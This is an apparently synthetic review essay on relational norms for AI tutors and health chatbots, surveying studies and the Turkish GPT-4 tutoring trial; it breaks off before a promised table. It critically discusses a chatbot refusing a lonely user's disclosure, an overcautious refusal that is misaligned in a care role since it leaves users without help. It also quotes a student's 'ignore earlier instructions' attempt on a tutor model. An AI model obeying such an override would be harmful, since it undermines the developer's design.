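# Designing AI roles in tutoring, patient care and clinical assistance: the evidence

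## Social roles, the norms attached to them, and AI systems that fill them

A social role is the position one person holds toward another, such as teacher toward student or doctor toward patient. Each role brings expectations about how both sides should behave, which people mostly notice when somebody breaks them. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, developers have built conversational AI systems for many such roles using large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce fluent replies). Some of these systems tutor schoolchildren. Patient-facing systems talk with patients or the public about their health, while clinical assistants advise or check a health professional who remains responsible for the decision. Psychologists and philosophers have only recently begun to study whether people's expectations of a human tutor or nurse carry over to a machine in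 the same role, and whether they should.

### The relational norms model

Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025), in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, start from the idea that people who deal with each other face recurring coordination problems over who decides, who helps whom and who owes what. Societies settle on solutions, which the paper calls cooperative functions. A relational norm is a shared expectation about whether, and how strongly, a given type of relationship should serve one of these functions.

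The model has four functions. Care means giving help because the other person needs it, without expecting a particular return. Transaction means exchange in which each side keeps count of what it gives and receives. Hierarchy lets people with unequal authority act together for mutual benefit, with one directing and the other following. Mating covers sexual and romantic bonds. Most relationships call for a mixture of these functions and rule out at least one.

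Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) measured these mixtures in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*. They asked 423 US adults to picture the best possible version of each of 20 relationships and to rate, from −100 to +100, how far it should serve each function. Boss and employee scored 85 for hierarchy, 8 for care and −92 for mating. Teacher and student clustered with boss and employee and with parents and young children, all relationships of very unequal authority. A separate group of 1,320 people then judged how wrong everyday acts would be, such as walking away from someone who is crying, within one of ten relationships. The first group's ratings alone explained 30 per cent of the variation in these judgments, while how unusual the act seemed explained 8 per cent.

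Ratings of the exchange function, which the researchers called "reciprocity", did not predict how harshly people judged breaches of it. The researchers suspected that they had combined two things, keeping count and looking after each other's needs, and later versions of the model use the narrower "transaction" instead. The ten relationships in the second stage also did not include teacher and student or doctor and patient. So for the roles that matter most here, the study offers at best a record of what people think the relationship should be like, and only in the United States. Expectations differ elsewhere, as in earlier research cited in the study, which found that people in Mysore, in southern India, expected care from a wider circle than people in New Haven did.

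Still, the model gives a usable description of both roles. A teacher has authority over a student and uses it for the student's good, which sometimes means refusing what the student wants now. Care and hierarchy are hard to separate in such a refusal. A doctor also combines care with authority, but that authority has shrunk over recent decades as medicine has moved from "doctor knows best" toward decisions shared with the patient. Patients also accept that nurses are paid for their work, whereas charging a friend for listening would violate the norms of friendship.

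The model describes the expectations people hold, and some of those may be bad, so it does not establish what the norms ought to be.

### One reply in two roles

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to AI and begins with a short exchange. A user writes to a chatbot about feeling lonely and depressed, with nobody to talk to. The chatbot apologizes, says the conversation has to move to another topic because the user's personal life is off limits, and recommends looking into other resources. A reader cannot tell from the wording alone whether this reply is cruel or properly professional.

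Suppose the chatbot is a mental health screener in a wellness app. Its role is to find out who is in distress, so a user who reports loneliness has done what the app invites people to do. Care is its main function, and a reply that closes the subject fails at it completely. Earp and colleagues expect a user who got this reply to feel surprised or angry and perhaps to complain to customer support. They suggest the reply would look like a programming error or an incoherent design choice.

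The same refusal reads differently when it comes from a mathematics tutor. The student came for algebra, and the tutor's authority covers the lesson. Its care is mostly for the student's progress, and nobody built or tested it to counsel a depressed teenager. Here the refusal looks like a deliberate guardrail that keeps the purpose of the conversation clear. The student may still be frustrated, or embarrassed at having said too much to the wrong listener, but will probably understand.

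*Normative Relationship Functions Predict Emotion Expression Appropriateness and Perception Frequency* (Chughtai, Earp and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the psychology behind this contrast. In three studies, people found it more appropriate to express emotion in a relationship the more it was supposed to provide care, and less appropriate the more it was supposed to be transactional. That fits a sales agent or a financial adviser, which Earp and colleagues mention alongside the tutor. It fits the tutor less well, because teaching also involves care.

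The tutor half of the example is a little too simple. Most people would expect a human mathematics teacher who heard this from a pupil to tell someone, not just mention "other resources" and go back to quadratic equations. Later in the same paper, Earp and colleagues propose an AI tutor that can give limited emotional support, with clear boundaries that stop it from becoming a friend. This seems closer to what a decent teacher does. Refusing to become a counsellor fits the tutor's role, but a vague referral is inadequate for either role.

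### What changes when the partner is a machine

People treat AI systems in some of the ways they treat each other. They are polite to voice assistants and comfort companion chatbots whose messages express sadness. But AI differs from people in several ways, so it is doubtful that the norms of a human role will apply unchanged when an AI fills it.

AI systems have no evident needs of their own. Earp's group and Reinecke's both assume, while acknowledging debate, that present systems feel nothing and so have no welfare to protect. Care then goes only from the system to the person, who has nobody to repay. This may be a relief to a patient who hates to be a burden. It also means that the system gives up nothing when it appears concerned, and people often value attention partly because it is scarce.

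AI systems also don't tire. A tutor that explains fractions as patiently the ninth time as the first has an obvious advantage over a teacher at the end of a long day, and someone with a shameful symptom may find it easier to type it to a machine than to tell a nurse. However, *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the possibility that people who get used to constantly attentive systems will hold human partners to a standard they cannot meet. Earp and colleagues cite early evidence that people who have dealt with AI agents come to expect immediate help from human agents too. Constant availability may also have a drawback in teaching, since a pupil who knows that the teacher is busy has some reason to try the problem alone first.

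An AI system arguably cannot have legitimate authority if that requires the ability to take responsibility for a decision. Users may still defer to the system because it is so often right, and Earp and colleagues expect such informal hierarchies to form without anyone's approval.

The provider is the company or other body that supplies the AI system and controls how it behaves. Earp and colleagues describe a layered relationship, in which the user deals with the AI system but also has a second, usually commercial, relationship with the provider. Human life has partial parallels. A patient sees a doctor and also has an insurer with interests of its own. Parents pay a nanny, whose relationship with the child is still one of care and authority. But parents who have to let a nanny go will normally try to prepare the child, because they care about the child, whereas a provider has no such built-in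 reason to care what happens to a user when it changes or withdraws a product.

After a software update to Replika, an app that offers AI companions, the companions stopped responding to sexual advances. In the model's terms, the provider had removed mating from the relationship and kept care, and some users reported distress. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) likewise describes people who negotiate at length with the platform behind their AI companion. A tutor or a clinic's chatbot is less intimate, but a provider is also involved in the relationship, often with a school or hospital between it and the user. A chatbot funded by advertising might give commercially slanted advice to someone who believes the relationship is one of care. However, people can now run some openly available models on their own computers with little or no provider involvement.

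### Designed norms, expected norms and mismatches

A provider decides an AI tutor's manner to a greater degree than anyone decides a human tutor's. A designed norm is the behaviour that a system's makers or deployers build into its role. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presents the company's document on how its models should behave, gives an example in which a developer has instructed the model to act as a mathematics tutor for a ninth-grade student, offering hints one step at a time and never the full solution. The student tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and solve the problem. Under OpenAI's rules the developer's instruction takes precedence, so the student should get a hint. OpenAI's *Instruction hierarchy challenge* gives the full ranking, which puts system instructions first, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and the output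 of software tools.

An expected norm is the behaviour that users, or other people the system affects, think the role calls for. A role can have several at once. For example, the student with the garden problem wants an answer tonight, while the student's teacher presumably wants the student to be able to factor a quadratic by the end of term.

A mismatch is a difference between designed and expected norms, or between either of them and what the person needs. Not every mismatch is a fault. The student who demands a solution and receives a hint may be better off for it. The screener that changes the subject meets neither the user's expectations nor the user's needs. A mismatch is hardest to detect when a system does just what its users expect but leaves them worse off, because they have no reason to complain.

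Expectations may also change. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) describes AI companionship as a "normative vacuum", in which users are unsure whether ideas such as loyalty and exclusivity apply. AI tutors and clinical systems are better placed because they can start with the existing norms of schools and hospitals, but researchers have to find out how much of those norms people want to keep.

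### Three kinds of evidence

Surveys record what people say they expect. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, for example, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked US adults about seven relationships. Observation, chat logs and experiments show how people behave with a system, while other studies measure learning or health outcomes. The best design for studying these outcomes is usually a randomized controlled trial. It assigns people or groups to conditions by chance, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the condition rather than to the sort of person who chose it.

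The three can disagree. Surveys often ask about an ideal or an imagined future, and people are not good at predicting how they will act in a conversation they have never had. They may not even notice how they are acting. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (Gulay, Picco and colleagues, 2025) describes three workshops with 22 qualitative researchers, who filled in a survey about their attitudes, worked on interview transcripts with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Perplexity, and then discussed the experience. The way participants described their relationship with AI often differed from the way they treated it in their chats. They approached it as a tool, then dealt with it in ways that resembled human social contact. The participants were a small group of volunteers who had answered a poster about "human-AI relational dynamics", so the study shows that the gap exists but provides little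 evidence of how common it is. Reinecke's group cites a related finding that people may act as though an AI system wants things, such as money, while denying outright that it does.

Behaviour does not always predict outcomes either. A student who uses a tutor every evening and likes it may be copying out answers. A patient may faithfully follow wrong advice, or get good advice but be unable to reach a clinic. Evidence other than outcomes still matters, because a trial that measures blood pressure cannot show whether patients want to be told that a machine wrote to them.

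### Reading the numbers

Studies that measure scores often report an effect in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and dividing a difference by it lets readers compare results from different tests. In the 2021 survey, ratings of reciprocity averaged 54.23 points above the neutral midpoint, with a standard deviation of 49.64, so the effect was 54.23 ÷ 49.64, or about 1.09 standard deviations. If a tutor raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and scores follow a bell curve, a student from the middle of the class would move ahead of about 58 per cent of an untutored class.

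An odds ratio compares how often something happens in two groups by dividing the odds in one group by the odds in the other. The odds are the number of people to whom it happens divided by the number to whom it does not. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Suppose 50 of 100 patients choose the right level of care without help and 60 of 100 choose it with a chatbot. The odds are 50/50 = 1 without help and 60/40 = 1.5 with the chatbot, so the odds ratio is 1.5. The share of patients who chose correctly rose by only a fifth, from 50 to 60 per cent, so readers who take "1.5" to mean "50 per cent more likely" will overestimate the effect. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of percentages for rare events, but further from 1 for common ones.

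An estimate from a sample could have been different with other participants. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Earp and colleagues tested whether people judge acts more harshly in socially closer relationships, and the interval for the slope relating closeness to harshness ran from −0.04 to 0.39. This range includes zero, so the data are compatible with no link, but they are also compatible with a fairly substantial one. "No significant effect" therefore does not mean "no effect". For an odds ratio, the value that indicates no link is 1 rather than zero. The interval accounts only for chance variation between samples, not for errors caused by a biased sample or a badly chosen test.

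The evidence may also be out of date. Each trial tested a particular model with particular instructions, and makers had often replaced the model by the time the results appeared or soon after. Error rates go out of date fastest, since a newer model may make far fewer mistakes on the same questions. Findings about people, such as what students do when an AI tutor will give them the answer, probably last longer, but that is a guess until someone repeats the trial with a current system.

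## A survey of what people expect of AI in seven relationships

People expect a human teacher to have authority over a student and never to flirt with one. Reinecke and colleagues studied which of these kinds of expectations people still hold when one of the two is a machine. They surveyed 432 US adults, a sample representative by gender, about seven relationships: fellow workers, supervisor and assistant, teacher and student, mental health provider and patient, customer and seller, long-term romantic partners, and close friends. Participants imagined a world ten years ahead in which AI agents exist. Depending on the condition, they read about two humans or about a human and a superintelligent AI, a hypothetical system that consistently and significantly outperforms people.

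They then rated how far each party should, or should not, behave in line with care, hierarchy, transaction and mating, the four functions of the relational norms model. Rating each party separately matters because care may go only from the AI to the person. The researchers also asked whether people feared AI in these roles, whether they considered such relationships "real", and whether they thought AI systems were sentient or autonomous, but have not reported these answers.

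Reinecke and colleagues presented the survey at a convention in Bristol in January 2025. Their three-page account in the proceedings contains no group sizes and no average ratings for any role. They do not seem to have published a fuller version since, and nobody seems to have repeated the survey.

### Comparing whole distributions

Average ratings can hide disagreement. If all respondents were indifferent to a human teacher giving orders, while half strongly favoured an AI teacher doing so and half strongly opposed it, the average rating would be neutral for both teachers.

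Reinecke and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions of ratings, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. To calculate it, one takes a point on the rating scale and finds the share of people who gave that rating or a lower one, once for the human pair and once for the human and AI pair. One repeats this at every point on the scale. The statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two shares:

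D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Here F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of the first and second groups that gave a rating of x or lower. D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when every rating in one group is below every rating in the other. D is 0.5 in the example of the divided respondents.

For romantic behaviour between teacher and student, the two shares differed by at most 8 percentage points anywhere on the scale (D = 0.08), and people rejected such behaviour whether or not the pair included an AI. For transaction between romantic partners, the largest gap was 15 points (D = 0.15).

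Both comparisons had a corrected p-value of 1.00, which does not prove that the ratings were the same. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Researchers who make many comparisons will get some low p-values by chance. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by multiplying each p-value by the number of comparisons and capping the result at 1. If Reinecke and colleagues made 28 comparisons, one for each function in each relationship, any original p-value above about 0.036 would have become 1.00.

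If half of the 432 people rated each version, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.13 or more in about one in twenty comparisons. The gap of 0.08 is well below that, but the gap of 0.15 would have counted as significant if it had been the only comparison. "No clear difference" would be a safer description of the ratings of transaction between romantic partners than the researchers' "marked similarity".

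### Care, romance and authority

Each of the four functions carried over to AI in some relationships but not in others. Views of the human and AI versions differed most on mating among the functions, and most for romantic partners among the relationships. More generally, Reinecke and colleagues found that people tended to resist care and mating between humans and AI. People also wanted the human to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship, even when the human held the traditionally subordinate position. For example, they thought a student and an AI teacher should have equal authority.

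These results match what Reinecke and colleagues predicted in their proposal for a research programme on human–AI norms. They expected resistance to costly care, romance and being under an AI's authority.

The care result is hard to interpret because D has no direction and the written summary does not separate the care an AI should give from the care it should receive. Developers of patient-facing systems have a serious problem if people object to an AI acting in a caring way, but may need to change little if people merely deny that they owe care to a machine. The researchers link the resistance to the "mutual emotional investment" that care and mating involve, which could fit either reading.

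Some of the resistance probably comes from knowing that the partner is a machine. Dolan (2026), in *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine*, reports an experiment in which AI systems created more emotional closeness than humans did in deep conversations, as long as participants believed they were talking to a person. Participants who knew they were talking to a machine felt less connected. A developer could therefore greatly improve a chatbot's caring language and still meet this resistance.

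### Teacher, mental health provider and assistant

People wanted a student and an AI teacher to have equal authority, which is far from the human norm. In the 2021 survey by Earp and colleagues, US adults placed teacher and student among the most unequal relationships. Equal authority also seems awkward for tutoring, since a tutor that withholds an answer is overruling the student.

However, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) distinguishes reliance, authority and legitimacy, which the word "authority" can blur together. Reliance is whether and how people use a system's output. Authority is the decision rights and expectation of compliance that an organisation attaches to that output. Legitimacy is whether people regard the arrangement as appropriate. The survey mostly concerns legitimacy. A student might rely completely on an AI tutor's algebra and still deny that it has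 any right to give orders. If a school decides that its tutoring software will give only hints, the authority to withhold answers belongs to the school. People who reject an AI teacher's authority might well accept that arrangement, but Reinecke and colleagues did not ask about it.

They give no separate result for the mental health provider. Care is the main purpose of this role, so the general resistance to care matters more here than for a tutor. Other surveys suggest that the resistance may be weaker than it sounds. Kubota, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived human-robot relational structures*, showed 510 people in Japan nine diagrams of who contributes to whom and whose goals a relationship serves. Participants chose the ideal diagram for a cleaner and for a counsellor, who could be a human, a humanlike android or a machine-like robot. For cleaning, they favoured balanced exchange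 with a human but preferred the machine-like robot to contribute more than they did. For counselling, their choices did not differ significantly between the human and the robots, perhaps because even a human counsellor listens without expecting the client to listen in return.

*When AI Gives Advice* (2025) covers chatbots closer to those now in use. The researchers asked 148 undergraduates at a North American university to pick the most important qualities for a "coach/counselor" bot and for a "friend/companion" bot. The students associated the friend with warmth, humour and help in understanding their emotions, but they valued active listening and validation in both. So they did want a basic form of care from a counselling bot, though not everything they associated with a friend.

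An AI assistant raises fewer difficulties because the human directing it already has the authority that people want humans to keep. Reinecke and colleagues speculated that expectations of humans and AI would be most similar in common, low-stakes roles such as this. Their survey report does not specify which role the AI had in the supervisor-assistant pair.

People who use voice assistants see the relationship as unequal. Tschopp, Gieselmann and Sassenberg (2023), in *Servant by default?*, surveyed 729 frequent users of products such as Alexa and Siri, mostly in the UK, in two studies. On a scale from 1 to 7, hierarchy averaged 4.74 in the first study, exchange 4.29 and peer-like bonding 2.46. The second study gave almost the same figures. The hierarchy items, such as "You are like leader and follower", do not specify who leads. The researchers take the user to be the master. That is surely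 right for a device that switches on lights when told to, but the items would need rewording for a tutor.

The evidence on clinical assistants comes from a different source. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a British interview study about care during childbirth in which participants agreed that AI should have a supporting role and that people should have the final say. It also describes a 2021 survey at a university in Cyprus, where almost 60 per cent of medical students and 48 per cent of faculty agreed that the doctor's opinion should prevail when doctor and AI differ. Some people therefore prefer human authority even when they are not imagining a superintelligence. This preference is far from universal, however, as about half of the medical faculty in the Cyprus survey did not endorse it.

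### An imagined machine and a stated opinion

The word "superintelligent" could have made people want AI to have either less authority or more. People who worry that such a system might replace or exterminate humanity have a reason to keep authority in human hands that hardly applies to tutoring software. But people also have more reason to defer to a teacher that surpasses every human than to a chatbot that makes mistakes, so they might want today's systems to have even less authority. A third condition describing a present-day chatbot would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

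People who say they resist AI authority may also not resist it in practice. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, tested this with 977 US users of Prolific, an online research platform. Each participant saw 20 coins worth 10 cents each, one of which disappeared every second, and could press a button at any time to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign on the screen changed to a plus, which took 12 seconds, so obeying cost $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one.

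When ChatGPT had supposedly chosen the rule, 64.3 per cent of participants followed it, compared with 63.9 per cent when another Prolific user had chosen it. Participants also had similar beliefs in both conditions about whether other people would follow the rule and whether they ought to.

This result is evidence against a strong aversion to obeying machines, but it does not show that people accept an AI as their boss. Neither the AI nor a stranger on Prolific has authority over participants, so the experiment compares two weak rule-setters. The rule also appeared in the researchers' instructions, so some participants may have been obeying the researchers. Waiting twelve seconds for a plus sign is also different from arguing with an AI tutor every evening, as a student might.

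The workshops by Gulay and colleagues gave a small example of the same gap. In the survey, one participant expressed strong discomfort about losing agency to AI. In the chat log, that participant first treated the AI as a tool to master, then explored questions jointly with it, and ended up in what the researchers call a "pedagogical hierarchy".

### Answers from other countries

Americans may be unusually wary of AI in human roles. Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. On a scale from 0 to 100, average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. A survey of Americans alone therefore probably overstates the resistance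 a developer would meet in many other countries.

To help explain these fears, Dong and colleagues also asked participants to rate how far each job requires eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and competence, and how far AI at its full potential could have them. People were more afraid of AI in a job when they thought it would fall short of the job's requirements. The link was tiny for individuals. Each additional trait that AI could match went with about one point less fear, and the number of matching traits explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in fear. It explained about 40 per cent of the variation in the averages for each job in each country. The model is therefore somewhat useful for predicting how a country will react to AI doctors, but almost no use for predicting an individual patient's reaction.

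Cultural groups also differ in their views on care and hierarchy in relationships with AI. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, analysed answers from 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read about one of six future systems, including an educational AI and one that manages well-being, and described an ideal version. On a five-point scale of importance, European Americans rated control over AI about half a point higher than Chinese participants did, and a sense of connection with AI 1.2 points lower. African Americans resembled European Americans on control and fell between the other two groups on connection.

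Ge and colleagues also asked participants to choose between pairs of descriptions. The table gives the percentage of each group who chose the listed description over its opposite.

| The ideal AI … | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives care and also needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| maintains a personal connection with people | 21% | 36% | 66% |
| interacts with people on terms made by AI | 20% | 20% | 52% |

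About half of the Chinese participants preferred an AI that sets the terms, which is evidence against a universal demand for human authority. The comparison with European Americans is rough, because the Chinese group was younger (32 on average, against 40) and 70 per cent male. The figures also combine all six systems, and someone might welcome initiative from an AI that monitors endangered species but not from one that teaches children.

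### Whether expectations should guide design

Reinecke and colleagues argue that people's intuitions are one input to ethics, but they do not think a survey can settle how AI ought to behave. In their view, nobody can argue carefully about which norms to adopt without knowing which norms people have. They also point out that general principles are too vague to apply without knowing the role. "Respect for privacy", for example, permits different questions from a close friend than from an employer, and presumably from an AI companion than from an AI work assistant.

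They propose ways to decide how much weight to give an intuition. A widely shared judgement deserves some weight if it is robust and responds to good reasons, while one that changes with irrelevant details, such as the wording of a question, deserves less. When groups disagree because they hold different but reasonable ethical commitments, each view may deserve comparable weight. Another procedure, collective reflective equilibrium in practice, combines the preferences of those affected with expert judgement and ethical principles to produce a policy recommendation.

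By these standards, the demand for equal authority with an AI teacher does not yet deserve much weight. It comes from one sample and one description of AI, and nobody knows whether it would hold if either changed. The programme calls for researchers to vary how they describe the AI, repeat the surveys over time and across cultures, and test whether the ratings predict a new group's moral judgements about specific acts, such as an AI companion teasing a sad user. It also calls for them to observe how people talk to humans and to AI.

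The most direct objection is that expectations can be mistaken. Students may be wrong about how they learn, and patients about which symptoms matter. Reinecke and colleagues can accept this, since they treat intuitions as evidence, which other considerations may outweigh. But it limits the use of surveys. For example, whether a tutor should withhold answers depends heavily on what students learn when it does, and only a study of learning can measure that.

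Expectations also change, as patients' expectations of doctors have. Reinecke and colleagues suggest that experience with AI might make relationships between human teachers and students more egalitarian. *Large Language Lovers* compares the possible influence of AI companions with that of email, which changed how quickly people expect colleagues to reply. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* describes users' preferences as evolving through mutual influence between the user and the AI system. If so, when a developer asks people who have used a product for a year what they want, their answers partly reflect the product's effect on their preferences.

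Providers have some power over the evidence of what people expect from AI. In another part of their study, Kubota and colleagues varied what the cleaner or counsellor said. It might offer to do anything to help, ask for praise when the cleaning was done, or request help with the harder tasks. These lines had more influence on the relationship participants expected than the speaker's human or machine appearance did. A company writes such lines for its own products, so it could create an expectation and later cite it as customer demand. Many people would object to this if they noticed. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the trait people most often rejected was influencing users' opinions, which 18 per cent of respondents opposed.

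Tschopp and colleagues called the same technology a "voice assistant" for some participants and "conversational AI" for others. Under both labels, hierarchy came first, exchange second and peer bonding last. A single label in a questionnaire is a weak test of what years of marketing can do, but the result suggests that expectations also have other sources, probably including what the devices do.

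Reinecke and colleagues acknowledge a related danger in their own research programme. A company that knows what people expect from a caring partner could use this to design an AI that extracts financial or medical information, and one that knows how people respond to authority could use that to influence their decisions. Many Chinese participants preferred an AI that needs care, which poses a similar problem. If the system has no needs, a developer can satisfy that preference only by faking them.

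It is also unclear whose expectations should count. In *The Fragility of AI Companionship*, users of AI companions doubted whether their relationships were legitimate, partly because stereotypes portray such relationships as deviant. A survey of the general public records some of the same attitudes, mostly from people who will never use a companion app. With an AI tutor, parents have a stake as well as students and teachers.

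Expectations seem to deserve most weight when they concern a person's right to decide, as with the final say in childbirth. Overruling a patient there would be wrong even if the AI's choice turned out well. Expectations deserve much less weight as predictions of what will work. A student's claim to equal authority with an AI tutor could reasonably include the right to end the session, to ask for a human teacher and to get an explanation when the tutor gives a hint instead of a solution. Showing that it also includes a right to the answer would take a separate argument, with evidence about learning.

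## A mathematics tutor that gave answers and one that gave hints

In the autumn of 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested whether students at a large high school in Turkey learn less from a tutor that gives them answers. They gave some mathematics classes an ordinary chatbot and others one that offered hints. Both ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the lessons and chatbots in detail.

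Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes, from grades 9 to 11, took part in four 90-minute sessions that together covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher went over a topic at the board, students worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted toward students' grades.

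The groups differed only in what they could use during the practice period. One group had textbooks and notes, the second also had the ordinary chatbot, and the third had the chatbot that gave hints. The researchers assigned whole classes to the groups, but the school fills its regular classes at random, so the groups should have been similar at the start. The main analysis covers 839 students and excludes the honours classes, which the school does not fill at random.

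### One problem, two sets of instructions

The two chatbots looked identical to students but used different prompts, the written instructions that GPT-4 received before a student's first message. Both prompts told GPT-4 to tutor a student. The ordinary chatbot's prompt also contained the problem and the request "Please follow the student's instructions carefully." The other chatbot's prompt also contained the correct solution, a list of mistakes that teachers expected, advice on responding to each, and a rule against ever giving the full solution.

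One problem for the eleventh grade asked for the equation of the line that passes through the point A(−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The solution has four steps:

1. Rewrite the given line as y = (2/3)x + 5/3, which shows that its slope is 2/3.
2. Recall that parallel lines have equal slopes, so the new line also has slope 2/3.
3. Put the slope and the point into the equation of a line: y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2).
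4. Simplify to y = (2/3)x + 13/3, or 2x − 3y + 13 = 0.

If a student typed "What is the answer?", the ordinary chatbot would typically reply with a worked solution, and the student could copy the last line.

The hint chatbot would ask what the student had tried. If the student had tried nothing, it would ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the student answered that the slope was 2, it would explain that the equation was not yet in a form that shows the slope. If the student suggested 2x − 3y + c = 0, it would confirm that this was right, but the student would still have to find c by substituting the point: 2(−2) − 3(3) + c = 0, so c = 13.

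Both chatbots were therefore called tutors, but the first was designed to do what the student says, which is the norm for an assistant.

### Practice scores and exam scores

Assisted performance is how well students do while they have help, whereas we can judge learning by what they can do later without it. The table gives average scores out of 100 in the Turkish trial, adjusted for earlier grades and for differences between teachers, graders and sessions.

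| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hint chatbot | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the hint chatbot raised them by 127 per cent. On the exam, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 5.4 points (17 per cent, or about 0.2 standard deviations) lower than students who had used only books. A simpler comparison without the adjustments, which the researchers had registered in advance, puts the loss at 3.5 points, or about 11 per cent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

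Hints removed nearly all of this harm but did not raise exam scores. The hint group scored 0.4 points below the textbook group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 points below to 2 points above. These students had more than doubled their practice scores but apparently learned no more than classmates who had got most of the practice wrong. One reason may be that the chatbot confirmed correct answers and could reveal the next step, so students could reach the right answer in practice after several corrections that they would not get in an exam.

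Students did not notice any of this. In a short survey after each exam, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse than the textbook group. Those who had used the hint chatbot thought they had done better on the exam, though they had not. In return for AI help, the ordinary chatbot group was willing to give up about two minutes more exam time than the textbook group, and the hint chatbot group about four minutes more. A school that chose a tutor based on student satisfaction would have had no warning about the ordinary chatbot.

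### How the answer replaces the practice

The harm probably arose because students asked for answers and the chatbot, acting as an assistant, supplied them. A student who was stuck, or who wanted to finish, could write down the answer and get the marks without remembering the rule about parallel lines or working out where to use it. A tutor would have insisted on that work. A teacher who collected the practice sheets would see better answers than the textbook class produced and have no reason to worry until the exam.

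The students' messages fit this account. In the ordinary group, about half to two thirds of the first messages about a problem, depending on the session, asked for the answer or just pasted in the question. By the fourth session, students in the hint group most often opened with their own attempt at an answer. These students also sent more messages per problem. Because classes were randomly assigned to the chatbots, the design seems to have changed what students asked for.

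But GPT-4 often got these problems wrong, so the ordinary chatbot might have taught students wrong methods. Bastani and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right 51 per cent of the time. Its errors lowered practice scores, but when it tended to use a wrong method on a practice problem, students did not do clearly worse on the matching exam problem. The researchers concluded that students were mostly copying answers without following the reasoning.

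In the same analysis, the estimated exam loss was 5.4 points overall but 3.5 points for problems that GPT-4 always got right, and the smaller loss was not statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-4's errors may therefore have caused part of the harm. On problems that GPT-4 always got right, the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores about as much as the hint chatbot did, so errors also explain most of the gap in practice scores between the two. The trial gave the hint chatbot correct solutions and also forbade it to reveal them, so it cannot fully separate the effects of these two changes on learning.

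### A model that gets the answers right

Current models very rarely fail on school algebra, as GPT-4 sometimes did. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested what happens when the answers are correct, using GPT-5 and giving it the solution to each problem in advance. In their second experiment, US adults recruited online solved 11 fraction problems with or without this assistant. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and participants had three more problems to solve alone.

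The 308 people who had had access to the assistant solved 71 per cent of the final problems, while the 277 people in the control group solved 77 per cent. The difference was 0.20 standard deviations, almost the same as in Turkey. An earlier experiment by the same team found a larger gap, 57 against 74 per cent, but its exclusion rules removed more weak performers from the control group, which probably inflated the difference.

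The problem thus remains even when the assistant's answers are correct. How people used the assistant seems to matter more. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with the assistant said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems on their own. The 27 per cent who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about as many as the control group. People chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between the two groups might explain the gap, although both had done about equally well on a short test at the start.

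This experiment lasted 15 minutes and covered arithmetic that most participants had learned years earlier. They received no reward for correct answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about lost practice and motivation than about a term of mathematics lessons.

### An experiment in which ordinary ChatGPT helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit from a chatbot with no special instructions. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States worked in supervised computer rooms. Each had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone had a short introductory reading. The researchers randomly assigned some students access to AI, through an open ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, and about 70 per cent of those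 students used AI. The others had a search engine, Wikipedia and the library website.

All the students then took a five-question test without help. The group with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later, 205 students returned for a ten-question test and another essay, again without help. The gain was now 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations, p = 0.068). The best estimate is that some benefit lasted, but the data are just compatible with no lasting benefit.

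The first test is also less reliable because more students in the AI group admitted to breaking the rules. Excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the later result is more trustworthy in this respect, despite its larger p-value.

A research assistant read the chat logs and grouped the students who had used AI by how they used it. The table compares three groups with the control group, in standard deviations.

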